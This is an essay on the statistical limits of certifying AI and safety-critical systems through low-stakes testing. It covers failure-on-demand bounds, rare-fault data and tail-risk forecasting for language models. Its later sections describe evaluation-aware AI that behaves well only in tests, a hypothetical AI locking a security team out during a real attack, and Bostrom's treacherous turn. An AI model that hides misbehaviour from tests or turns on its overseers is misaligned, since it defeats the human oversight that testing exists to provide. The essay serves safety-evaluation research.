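# Why low-stakes testing cannot certify AI behaviour in real emergencies

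## What low stakes, emergencies and certification mean

Engineers check most safety equipment, and most AI systems, with low-stakes tests, in which a failure does little harm. These tests therefore lack some conditions of a real emergency, which is a rare event in which wrong action or delay does serious harm that nobody can undo in time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and driverless taxis run by Waymo stalled at dark traffic lights, some of them in the middle of the junction (Fortune, 2025). According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car at a dark light sometimes requests confirmation before it crosses. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many requests arrived together that some answers came late.

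The small outages had been a kind of test, and the robotaxis had passed it, which was some evidence that they were safe. Certifying a system takes much more, because someone has to justify, with stated confidence, the claim that the chance of a dangerous failure is below a stated limit.

### Two senses of "stakes"

People use the word "stakes" both for how much a decision matters in the world and for how much harm a failure does during a test. The two often differ. A crash in a flight simulator hurts no one, even when the simulated landing represents one with two hundred people aboard. But both can be low, as with a spam filter, whose mistakes do little harm in testing or in use. Sometimes the test itself is expensive. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that a full test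 would destroy the powder canisters that suppress explosions in chemical plants.

The main reason to test a system is that failures during a test do little harm. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who used to run the language model alignment team at OpenAI, built this idea into a formal model in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016). He defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we will not accept it even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. In one version of the model, the system first goes through a large number of training episodes, and only catastrophes that happen after training count against it.

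Lowering the stakes of a test usually means leaving out part of the real emergency. The simulator has no real fire, and the canister stays sealed. Whether the missing part matters depends on the system, and you can't judge that from the test's low stakes.

### The low-stakes setting

Christiano's later term, the low-stakes setting, describes the situation a system acts in, not the price of a test. A situation is low-stakes in his sense if a small number of decisions can never matter much, so that we care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it.

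A shop uses a program to sort its incoming email. A supplier changes the layout of its invoices, and the program starts putting them in the wrong folder. After a week somebody notices and adds the new invoices to the training data, and the program learns to file them correctly. The harm is a week of misfiled invoices. Nobody had to foresee the new layout, because the program could learn from the new invoices after they arrived.

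There is a bound to go with the definition. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate it while working out how an AI company might argue that an automated research assistant is safe. With a perfect training objective, the total loss, compared with a system that does what its operators want at every step, stays within the order of

ρk√T

where

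- ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the most harm one decision can do, measured as the gap between the best and the worst choice at that moment if every later decision is a good one;
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions;
- T is the total number of decisions.

"Within the order of" means that the formula leaves out a constant factor.

In rough outline, the argument behind it starts with an imaginary run in which the ideal system makes every decision. The real system's choices then replace the ideal ones one at a time. Each replacement loses at most ρ, so T of them lose at most ρT. That bound applies to a system that never learns. For mathematically well-behaved (convex) problems, the standard training method, which adjusts the model slightly after each error, provably reduces the T to √T. The k appears because the system may repeat the same mistake for k decisions before the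 correction reaches it.

Suppose the worst single decision costs one dollar, retraining lags by ten decisions, and the system makes a million decisions. Ignoring the constant factor, the bound on the total cost is 1 × 10 × 1,000, or 10,000 dollars, which is a cent per decision. After a hundred million decisions, the bound grows to 100,000 dollars, but the average falls to a tenth of a cent. The system may still behave badly whenever conditions change, but as long as ρk is small, each bad period is short and costs little, so it is enough to monitor the average.

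Modern neural networks aren't convex, so the proof doesn't cover them. Christiano expects a similar result to hold anyway, because any weakness in the training method also limits the well-behaved model used for comparison. He calls this argument heuristic, which seems right. The perfect objective is a larger assumption, because it requires someone to be able to score each decision correctly.

That last assumption is also why "low-stakes" doesn't mean "safe". Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps spread over years. AI systems could still gradually ruin such a world if people could not understand the steps. In an interview with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, he compared the people in such a future to a very rich person who keeps giving orders to subordinates, sees nothing come of them, and can't find out whom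 to hold responsible. No single decision is a disaster, but retraining doesn't help because the scoring it relies on has failed.

### When one decision can be catastrophic

Suppose a single decision can destroy everything of value in the situation. Then ρ equals the whole value at stake, and the bound ρk√T is at least that large. Since losses can't exceed the value at stake, the bound is still true but no longer rules anything out. Retraining doesn't help either, because it would happen only after the loss.

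In the Filan interview, Christiano gives the example of a system that works well but starts trying to kill everybody in one of every quadrillion decisions. Its average score would look superb. He adds that such a failure can happen in two ways, which are hard to tell apart in practice. Either the world changes and a rare situation becomes common, or the world stays the same and the system makes enough decisions for the rare situation to come up.

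Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that nearly all formal guarantees in learning theory assume the learner can recover from any mistake. These guarantees add up the payoffs from all decisions and require the average shortfall to approach zero. Suppose a system causes 1,000 disasters in its first million decisions and 10,000 in its first hundred million. Its disaster rate has dropped from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000, so by the usual measure it is learning well. For irreparable harm, Plaut and colleagues instead multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe on each decision, because the system has to survive every one. A system with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe on each decision has only about a 37% chance of getting through a thousand of them.

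A related paper, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), gives an example of how a guarantee can be technically sound but useless. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, a wrong move can put the learner in Hell permanently. Some definitions of success judge a learner only on how well it does from its current position. A learner in Hell meets that standard perfectly, because nothing it does there makes any difference.

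There are ways around this problem, but they need extra assumptions. Plaut and colleagues let the learner ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, a learner must either keep asking constantly or become nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour is learnable, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, the learner can come arbitrarily close to the mentor's safety record while asking less and less often. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) has no mentor, and the learner instead holds back when it is unsure. Both results are about particular mathematical models, and the mentor in the first always answers at once, which Waymo's cars could not count on in the blackout.

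Developers can also try to make the stakes low. Buhl and colleagues put their hypothetical research assistant in an offline data centre, let it work for a fixed period of perhaps 12 hours, take out a single report, and reset the machines. Their argument needs the system's error rate to stay low in use, and it relies on continual retraining to keep it low. They say this step fails in a high-stakes context, where even a few errors are too many. An emergency is almost by definition a high-stakes context, so a claim about how a system will behave in one cannot rest on its average behaviour.

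### Demands, profiles and certified claims

Safety engineers have had a way to state such claims for decades. Many safety systems, such as smoke alarms, rarely have to act. Each time such a system has to act is called a demand, and the probability of failure on demand is the chance that the system fails on a randomly chosen demand. An alarm that would stay silent in one fire out of a hundred has a probability of failure on demand of 0.01.

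HSE uses this measure for systems that have to act no more than once a year, such as a car's airbag, and counts failures per hour for those that act more often, such as its steering. The measure also applies to people. For an operator who must respond to an alarm in a well-designed plant, HSE's typical figure is one failure in ten demands. About one in a hundred is the best anyone can claim, even with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training.

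"Randomly chosen" here means chosen from the operational profile, which is the mix of situations the system meets in use, with their frequencies. A cash machine's profile includes a great many withdrawals, fewer balance enquiries, and an occasional power failure halfway through a payment. The probability of failure on demand depends on the profile, so the profile is part of the claim. Suppose a sprinkler system fails in one of every 1,000 ordinary fires, but in half of the fires that also knock out the water pumps. If one fire in a hundred knocks out the pumps, the probability of failure on demand is about 0.6%. If the same sprinklers are moved to an earthquake zone, where one fire in ten does so, the probability rises to about 5%.

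Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, describe what a tester could honestly tell a customer. The tester admits that the software might fail some day, but can say, at a stated level of confidence, that the probability of it running for 1,000 hours of processor time without a failure is at least 0.995 in an environment whose inputs have defined probabilities. Every part of this statement is needed, because nobody could check the 0.995 figure without the confidence level or the environment.

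To support such a statement, testers draw their test cases with the same probabilities that the cases have in real use. Strigini and Littlewood (1997), in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency, point out that testers of critical systems can't collect the data from real operation, because they have to know that a system is reliable before letting it operate. So they imitate real use, and the result is only as good as the imitation. In some fields the imitation can be very good. Aircraft makers have long experience of realistic ground rigs, and much critical software controls physical equipment whose behaviour engineers understand well. Strigini and Littlewood are less hopeful about business software, because a new product leads its users to do things that its designers never thought of.

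Emergencies are hard to profile because there are few of them. In *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, Bishop and Povyakalo consider the case where the mix of demands in testing differs from the mix in use, and work out what a tester may still claim. Their method is useful when the tester knows the kinds of demand but has their frequencies wrong. It's hard to see how it could help with a kind of demand that nobody has listed.

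How often a fault causes failures also doesn't show how much harm it can do. Strigini and Littlewood measure the "size" of a fault by how often it makes the software fail, and they cite a 1984 analysis of field data by Adams in which about 30% of the faults would each show up less than once in 5,000 years of use. To improve average reliability, it makes sense to leave such faults alone and look for the frequent ones. But 5,000 copies of the program accumulate 5,000 years of use every year, so even a fault this small matters if it can kill somebody.

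Failure rates for single units also mislead when engineers combine them as if the units failed independently. Two backup pumps that each fail on one demand in 100 would both fail on one in 10,000 if their failures were independent. But if both draw on a power supply that is dead on one demand in 200, both will fail at least that often. This is a common-cause failure, in which one condition disables several units or safeguards together. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* warns that reliability models that omit such failures may dangerously underestimate risk, because these failures remove the benefit of having a spare.

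### Four ways a passed test can mislead

A system can pass an honest, well-run test and still fail in an emergency for any of these reasons:

- The dangerous situation is too rare to appear in the test, like a fault that shows itself once in 5,000 years.
- The emergency differs in kind from the tests, as an icy road does for a driver who has practised only on dry ones.
- The emergency hits many units at once, and the tests tried them singly or a few at a time.
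- The system recognises the test and behaves differently in it, a possibility that AI researchers study under the name of evaluation awareness.

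## How many failure-free tests a safety claim needs

A system that gets through 1,000 demands without a failure might still fail on one demand in 2,000. Testers can use a simple formula to calculate how rare a failure must be that it could easily not appear in a given number of demands.

### The formula

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of demands, and each test is an independent random draw from the operational profile. The system handles any one demand correctly with probability 1 − p, so its chance of getting through n demands without a failure is

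(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 1,000, a run of 2,000 demands will be clean about 14% of the time, so even a clean run of that length isn't strong evidence that p is any lower. At 4,603 demands the chance drops just below 1%. A tester who sees that many successes in a row can say, with 99% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000. In general, n failure-free demands support a limit of p at confidence 1 − α when

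(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

where α is the risk of passing a system that is worse than the limit. For small p, the number of demands comes to about 3/p at 95% confidence and 4.6/p at 99%. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, tabulates the results, which look like this:

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Clean demands for 95% confidence | Clean demands for 99% confidence |
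|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |

Moving from 95% to 99% confidence takes about half as many tests again, but a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many.

The 99% means that a system worse than the limit had at most a 1% chance of passing, not that a system that passes has a 99% chance of being good enough. If a company submitted 1,000 designs that all just missed the limit, about ten would pass.

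The count of failure-free tests also starts again after a repair. Littlewood (2000) argues in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the cautious course is to treat a repaired program as new, because a bad fix can make it worse by any amount.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) lists two of the formula's conditions: whoever or whatever judges the results must never miss a failure, and test cases must occur with the same probabilities as in real use. Ladkin adds that one demand must not influence the next. Some nuclear protection systems meet this condition because they return to a fixed starting state after every demand, but an operating system usually doesn't. Ladkin describes a client who has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to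 run a safety function on it. Because the system's state builds up as it runs, everything between start-up and shut-down counts as a single test, and the same sequence of inputs will hardly ever occur twice. Ladkin thinks a valid estimate in such a case is close to infeasible.

The method works when the conditions hold and the limit is modest. Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, has a software protection system with a simpler hardware system as backup. Bishop and colleagues report that the software was originally supposed to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that a limit of one in 1,000 was sufficient, partly because of the hardware backup, and the regulators accepted that figure based on other evidence. After the regulators licensed the reactor, engineers ran a long series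 of statistically representative tests on the software, and the results supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

### Limits that would take a million years to check

Aircraft software has to meet much stricter limits. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion (10⁻⁹). At that limit, if the failure rate is constant, the system fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testing one unit would take an average of 1.14 million years to produce the first failure, and testing 10,000 units in parallel would take 114 years. A failure-free test that supports the limit at 99% confidence would take 4.6 times as long.

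There is a good reason for such an extreme requirement. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applies the similar limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour to 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. The chance of at least one such failure is about 10% for a single critical system, and each aircraft has many of them.

Testing can still take far too long when testers extrapolate from how a program improves as they repair it. Butler and Finelli applied this method to published data on a small program whose chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued and the program handled ten inputs a second, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the limit, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

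Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different route. They suppose that a program has run for t hours without failing and that the tester knows nothing else about it. The chance that it will run for another s hours is then

t / (t + s)

so the odds are even that it will last as long again as it already has. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Anyone who wants even odds of a billion failure-free hours has to start with a billion hours of testing, or with good reasons to trust the program before testing it.

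Such reasons are hard to find. Suppose a company's last ten projects all produced software that met its reliability target. If we knew nothing about the company beforehand, the chance that the eleventh will do so too is only 11 in 12, or about 92%. Engineers can also have two teams write the same program separately, so that one version can work when the other fails. But in experiments, the versions have failed together more often than they would by chance. One reason is that some inputs, very likely including emergencies, are hard for any team's program to handle, so when one version fails, the other is more likely to fail too.

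Littlewood has a more promising idea for systems like Sizewell B's, which is to pair the main program with a backup simple enough that it might be perfect. Nobody would believe that of a program with 100,000 lines of code. Suppose that the main system fails on one demand in 10,000 and that there is a 1% chance that the backup contains any fault at all. If the main system's failures are independent of whether the backup has a fault, the combination fails on at most one demand in a million. The 1% still has to be justified, but this independence is easier to believe than independence between the failures of two complicated programs.

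All of this concerns what people can show before they put a system into use. Some systems are that reliable. Littlewood points out that the service records of recent airliners bore out the safety claims their makers had made in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches, which reportedly kept to a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

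### When a tester can go faster

Butler and Finelli found one exception to their argument: systems that rarely receive inputs. The number of tests needed depends on how many inputs a system handles, not how many hours it runs. A flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second handles 360,000 on a ten-hour mission, and a failure on any one breaks the requirement. A system that gets one input a month will usually get none in ten hours, so it can fail on one input in about 14 million and still meet the requirement. If each test takes a tenth of a second, finding a failure at that rate would take 16 days on average.

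They don't think this helps much in practice. Slow systems usually take longer over each input, someone has to check every answer, and few slow systems are the kind of real-time software they were writing about. But it does matter for emergencies, because many emergency systems go months or years between demands. For these systems, the obstacle may be that the tester has to produce millions of realistic emergencies and know the right response to each, rather than the number of tests itself.

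*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini's look back at their earlier paper after about twenty years, describes the same shift. Computers had become so fast and cheap that testers could simulate very long test runs. The main doubt was no longer about the number of tests but about whether testers could trust the simulation and the program that marked the answers. Otherwise they thought their message still held, and some requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, a hundred times stricter than the figure for the whole protection system at Sizewell B.

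They also corrected other authors, who had often cited them as saying that nobody could ever justify a failure rate below one in 10,000 or one in 100,000. They had set no such limit, and they called the idea of one limit for all systems absurd. How low a failure rate a tester can justify depends on the system, the evidence and the money available.

### Faults that almost never appear

Adams's 1984 data on faults in large IBM systems help explain why testing gets so slow. Adams sorted the faults in nine products into eight classes by how long each fault would take to appear, in a table that Littlewood reproduces. Faults in the slowest class take an average of 60,000 months (5,000 years) to appear, and those in the fastest class take 19 months. In every product, the slowest class holds between 31% and 34% of the faults, and the fastest holds about 1% or less.

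Multiplying out the figures for the first product shows that the most frequent 0.7% of its faults cause about 40% of its failures, while the rarest third cause less than 1%. Testers therefore find the frequent faults early, and reliability improves quickly at first and then more slowly. In Littlewood's example of a command and control system, the estimated time between failures was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing and 40 failures. It was 1,054 seconds after 74,364 seconds and 130 failures. Nearly twelve times as much testing had increased the estimated time between failures less than fourfold.

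Testing leaves many faults that testers have almost no chance of finding. A fault that appears on average once in 5,000 years of running time has about a 2% chance of appearing in 100 years. But in a program with 1,000 such faults, one will appear about every five years.

### How averages hide emergencies

The formula bounds the average failure rate over all demands. This is a serious weakness if emergencies are only a small part of them.

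Suppose one case in 10,000 is an emergency, and a system handles every routine case correctly but fails in 10% of emergencies. A million cases drawn from everyday use will include about 100 emergencies and about ten failures, a failure rate of 0.001%, which looks excellent. A tester who runs only 4,600 cases will probably see no emergencies, and has about a 95% chance of seeing no failures. If none appear, the tester can certify that the system fails in fewer than one case in 1,000. The certificate is correct, but the system still fails in one emergency in ten.

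Now suppose the tester removes the emergencies and the system passes a million routine cases. It would have passed them even if it failed in every emergency, so the result is no evidence about emergencies, however many routine cases the tester adds.

The obvious remedy is to test emergencies separately. At 99% confidence, 44 emergency tests without a failure are enough to support a failure rate below 10%, and about 4,600 are enough to support one below 1 in 1,000. If one case in 10,000 is an emergency, finding 4,600 of them by randomly sampling everyday use would take about 46 million cases, so in practice testers have to construct them. The constructed cases then have to resemble real ones. Standby diesel generators present the same problem, since a generator that starts reliably on test days may face different conditions in a real power loss.

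It is also hard to know what to construct. Ladkin describes assessors who asked a developer whether some moderately critical software depended on GPS signals. The developer said it didn't, because it had no need to know its location and its makers had deliberately avoided any such dependence. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly. No number of tests with a normal GPS signal would have revealed the dependence.

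Another of Ladkin's examples is the maintenance mode in some critical software. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops doing its normal job. The supplier's records usually contain no operation in this mode. If a customer's equipment occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input matches the records perfectly.

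### Starting from what an expert believes

An assessor who can't run enough tests may want to count other evidence too, such as the quality of the design. In Bayesian inference, the assessor uses this evidence to assign a probability to every possible failure rate, then updates these probabilities as test results come in. But few experts can honestly supply all these probabilities, and the answer can depend heavily on the ones they make up.

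Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from experts. In Bishop and colleagues' version, the expert makes one statement, such as "I am 99% confident that this system fails on no more than one demand in 2,000." The calculation then uses the worst case consistent with that statement. Before any testing, the worst case is that the system fails on exactly one demand in 2,000 if the expert is right, and on every demand if the expert is wrong. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore just under 1.05%, nearly all of it from the 1% chance that the expert is wrong.

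A few tests make a large difference. After 50 failure-free demands, the worst-case figure falls from 1.05% to 0.057%, because a system that failed on every demand, or even on a tenth of them, would almost certainly have failed at least once by then. But more tests can't bring the figure below 0.05%, the expert's original one in 2,000, unless the expert also states some confidence in a stricter limit or gives some probability to the system having no faults at all.

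The method is useful for catching overconfidence. During the Sizewell B discussions, some people seem to have argued that if they were reasonably confident of a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, they could safely treat one in 1,000 as a fact. Bishop and colleagues calculate that, before any testing, this would require 99.91% confidence in the one-in-10,000 figure.

### When the tests resemble one another

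The calculations so far assume that tests are independent. Suppose a camera system fails completely in fog, and one day in ten is foggy. A tester who runs a million tests in one afternoon has a 90% chance of picking a clear day and getting a perfect record. The failure rate over the year is still 10%, and the million tests provide about as much evidence as one.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds this possibility to conservative Bayesian inference. Its model has two parameters: x, the probability of failure on demand, and λ, the probability that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every test has the same outcome, as in the fog example, and the chance of passing all of them is 1 − x however many there are.

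They then imagine three assessors who want to show that a system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000. All three think the tests are probably independent, but each sees a 5% chance that the tests are alike in this way and another 5% chance that successes and failures tend to alternate. As failure-free tests accumulate, each assessor's worst-case confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero.

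Good test results can make an assessor less confident in a system, as a simplified example shows. Suppose the assessor thinks there is a 95% chance that the system is good, with a failure rate of one in 20,000 and independent tests. The assessor gives the other 5% to the system being bad, with a failure rate of one in 1,000 and tests that all give the same result. A good system would have a 37% chance of passing 20,000 tests without a failure, and a bad one would have a 99.9% chance. After 20,000 clean tests, the assessor's confidence that the system is good falls from 95% to about 88%. After 100,000, it is about 11%. Even a good system would probably have failed at least once by then, so it is more likely that something is wrong with the tests. They may be too easy, or the program that marks them may be missing failures.

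Real assessors need not be so pessimistic, because the fall to zero comes partly from the method's deliberately conservative assumptions. Salako and Zhao report preliminary signs that the effect is much weaker if the assessor allows some chance that the software is free of faults. But if the doubt is about the tests themselves, more tests of the same kind won't remove it. Doubt about alternating results made no visible difference, so a tester loses nothing by mixing hard cases with easy ones, provided the system passes them all.

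AI benchmarks often contain groups of similar questions, which may not be independent tests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. By the formula, a perfect score on 544 independent questions would support a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.8%, at 99% confidence. If the variants in each group always succeed or fail together, there are only 136 independent tests, and the limit rises to about 3.3%.

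Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models, and the best five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family of questions. Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. All five scored 100% when one success per family was enough, so they were able to answer but didn't always do so. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception.

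Every family started from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use. They do show how much the result depends on the way of counting. In an emergency, a system may get only one try, and an average over easy single tries can make it look more dependable than it is.

### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

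A pass-or-fail test doesn't record how close each pass came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses that information to predict failures too rare to appear in the test. This is the best answer so far to the argument that rare failures need enormous numbers of tests.

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a bad answer the query's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model gives each word, without waiting for a bad answer. A test with no failures still yields a range of these probabilities, perhaps one in a million for most queries and one in 1,000 for a few.

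The forecast comes from those few. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

which rises as p rises. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, the highest scores in many kinds of data follow a simple pattern:

log(share of queries scoring above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

This is a straight line on a graph. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. For example, they can use 1,000 queries to estimate how dangerous the worst query in 100,000 will be.

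To check the method, they had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst query in larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were. On multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being shut down, the method's forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of five percentage points.

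The forecasts' accuracy is impressive for such small samples, but it isn't enough to certify a system. Errors on the dangerous-substance queries could be large, and the average error across all settings was equivalent to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, whereas a tester who claims 99% confidence accepts a 1% risk of passing a bad system. Jones and colleagues list uncertainty estimates among the things still to add. For now, a developer could use the forecasts to decide where to look for problems before a release.

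In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) describe another way to reduce the number of tests needed. They alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and correct for the difference. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, they count each appearance of that answer as a thousandth of one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Without the alteration, 500 samples would have about a 5% chance of containing a harmful answer that rare.

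This works for rare answers to a query the tester already has, but it doesn't help find rare situations the tester hasn't thought of. Jones and colleagues do forecast behaviour on queries they haven't seen, but they assume those queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. They did not study what happens when the distribution changes, and they warn that attackers adapt and users find new uses for a model. They suggest updating the forecasts while the model is in use, which should help with gradual change. A sudden emergency leaves no time for updates, and it may have little in common with the ten worst queries from an ordinary week. The assumption also fails if a model can recognise a test, because the same query may then get a different answer in use.

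## Why a system that can recognise a test defeats sampling

Suppose one of two AI systems runs a company's computer network, and the security team doesn't know which. Both would do what the team tells them in every drill. In a real attack, one would still obey and the other would lock the team out. If the disobedient system can tell a drill from an attack, the team could run a million drills without learning which system it has.

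The argument has three premises:

1. Both systems respond in the same way to everything that happens in a test.
2. They respond differently in some real emergencies.
3. The testers have nothing to go on except the responses in tests.

If all three hold, the team would see the same results whichever system it had, so it needs something other than these results to rule out the disobedient one.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves a version of this for language models. A model counts as evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on any signal that correlates with the test, even a weak one. When such a model passes, the tester learns only that it is one of the possible models that comply under those test conditions, and some of those may behave very differently elsewhere. This holds whether the model has overfitted to the test format or is deliberately behaving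 well for the test, because the results look the same.

Santos-Grueiro doesn't conclude that tests are useless, and a small calculation shows why. Suppose the team initially gives a system a 90% chance of being good, a 9% chance of misbehaving openly, and a 1% chance of misbehaving only outside tests. A long run of clean drills practically rules out open misbehaviour. The chance that the system is bad then falls from 10% to about 1.1%, but more drills won't lower it further.

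### How much a clean record can prove

The total variation distance measures how much tests differ from real situations. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that an event has in the two. If 30% of real emergencies happen at night but only 10% of tests do, the distance is at least 0.2. A failure by the system is also an event, so if d is the distance,

real failure rate ≤ test failure rate + d

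This is a standard result, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) includes a short proof. The distance has to cover everything the system can observe, including details the tester never thought about.

There is a direct link between d and how well anyone could tell tests from reality. A detector's balanced accuracy is the average of its success rate on tests and its success rate on real situations. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, derives the error rate of the best possible detector, which works out to a balanced accuracy of

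½ + d/2

The best detector can only guess when d is 0 and is always right when d is 1. If a detector is right 80% of the time, d is at least 0.6, and it may be higher because a better detector may exist. The bound then can't guarantee a real failure rate below 60%, even if the system never fails in tests. For example, 4,600 tests without a failure support a test failure rate below one in 1,000 at 99% confidence, so the bound guarantees a real failure rate below 60.1% at best. A million more tests without a failure would lower that figure by only about 0.1 percentage points.

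The worst case is possible. A detector that never mistakes a test for a real emergency and recognises 60% of real emergencies has a balanced accuracy of 80%. A system that fails exactly when this detector reports a real emergency would pass every test and fail in 60% of real emergencies.

This is a limit on what the tests prove, not a prediction that the system will fail 60% of the time, or ever. A cue that never appears in tests is far more dangerous than one that appears there less often than in real emergencies. Suppose the same 80% accuracy came from a detector that was right about 80% of tests and 80% of real emergencies. A system that failed whenever the detector reported a real emergency would also fail in 20% of tests, and the testers would notice at once. If the system can distinguish real emergencies from tests only by the detector's report, it can fail at most four times as often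 in real emergencies as in tests, so 4,600 clean tests would support a limit of about one failure in 250 real emergencies.

The bound is very demanding for strict limits. To certify a failure rate of one in 1,000 with it, d can't exceed 0.001, so even the best possible detector must have a balanced accuracy of at most 50.05%. Telling 50.05% from 50% would take more than a million examples, half of them real emergencies.

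Testers could instead try to estimate d directly. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes one method, in which testers sort tasks into fixed categories, compare how often each category occurs in testing and in use, and take half the sum of the absolute differences. If tests are 50% coding, 30% writing and 20% research, and real use is 40%, 30% and 30%, the estimate is 0.1. But if every email in the tests came from an invented company, these categories would not record it, and the true distance could be close to 1.

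### Why an emergency is hard to copy

A tester can copy the alarms, the urgent messages and the lack of time. Copying the stakes is harder, because a low-stakes test leaves them out by design. In a real emergency, the system has access to real equipment or money, can take irreversible actions, and has a real chance of succeeding if it is inclined to do something forbidden. The system can use all of these as cues that it is not being tested.

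Access, for example, is hard to fake. When a system makes a real payment, the money arrives, the bank's records change, and the recipient may write back. In a test, somebody has to fake the payment, the records, the recipient and anything else the system might look up, and the system can recognise the test by finding a single mistake. The opportunity itself can also look suspicious, since careful operators don't usually give a new system unsupervised use of the master password.

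Testers have advantages too. A system that waits for overwhelming proof that a situation is real will pass up most of its real chances. An operator can also reduce d by making real use look like a test, sending everyday work in the same format and through the same computers as the tests. This helps less with emergencies, because nobody can arrange them in advance.

Even tests that perfectly copied real use could miss rare misbehaviour. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that a system that can't tell training from use could misbehave at random, so rarely that it would probably pass the tests but eventually misbehave in use, where it spends much more time.

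### The treacherous turn

The best-known version of the argument is in philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, excerpted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. Bostrom imagines decades in which driverless vehicles and military robots have fewer accidents as they get smarter, leading people to conclude that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then build a much more general AI and test it in a sandbox, an enclosed environment where it can do no damage. It behaves as well as it could, so they let it out, and the outcome is disastrous. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and strikes once it is strong enough.

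The excerpt has two variations that are worse for testers than the main story. In one, an AI deliberately malfunctions in a reassuring way and lets the engineers shut it down. They think they have learned something and put more trust in the next system, which has similar goals, so even a failed test misleads them. In the other, an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy hides nothing at first. It gives helpful answers and earns money, and its behaviour changes only when it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

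Bostrom's story describes how such a thing could happen but is no evidence of how likely it is. It does show that a trend of improving safety can't establish that an AI is safe, because the treacherous AI produces the same trend.

Paul Christiano turned this worry into a technical problem. In *low stakes alignment*, he divides the problem of building AI that does what we want into the low-stakes setting and the handling of catastrophes, and admits that he doesn't quite know how to formulate the second part. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts his standard that a model should do well on average and behave acceptably every time. The obvious way to pursue it is to search for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably and train it to behave well on them.

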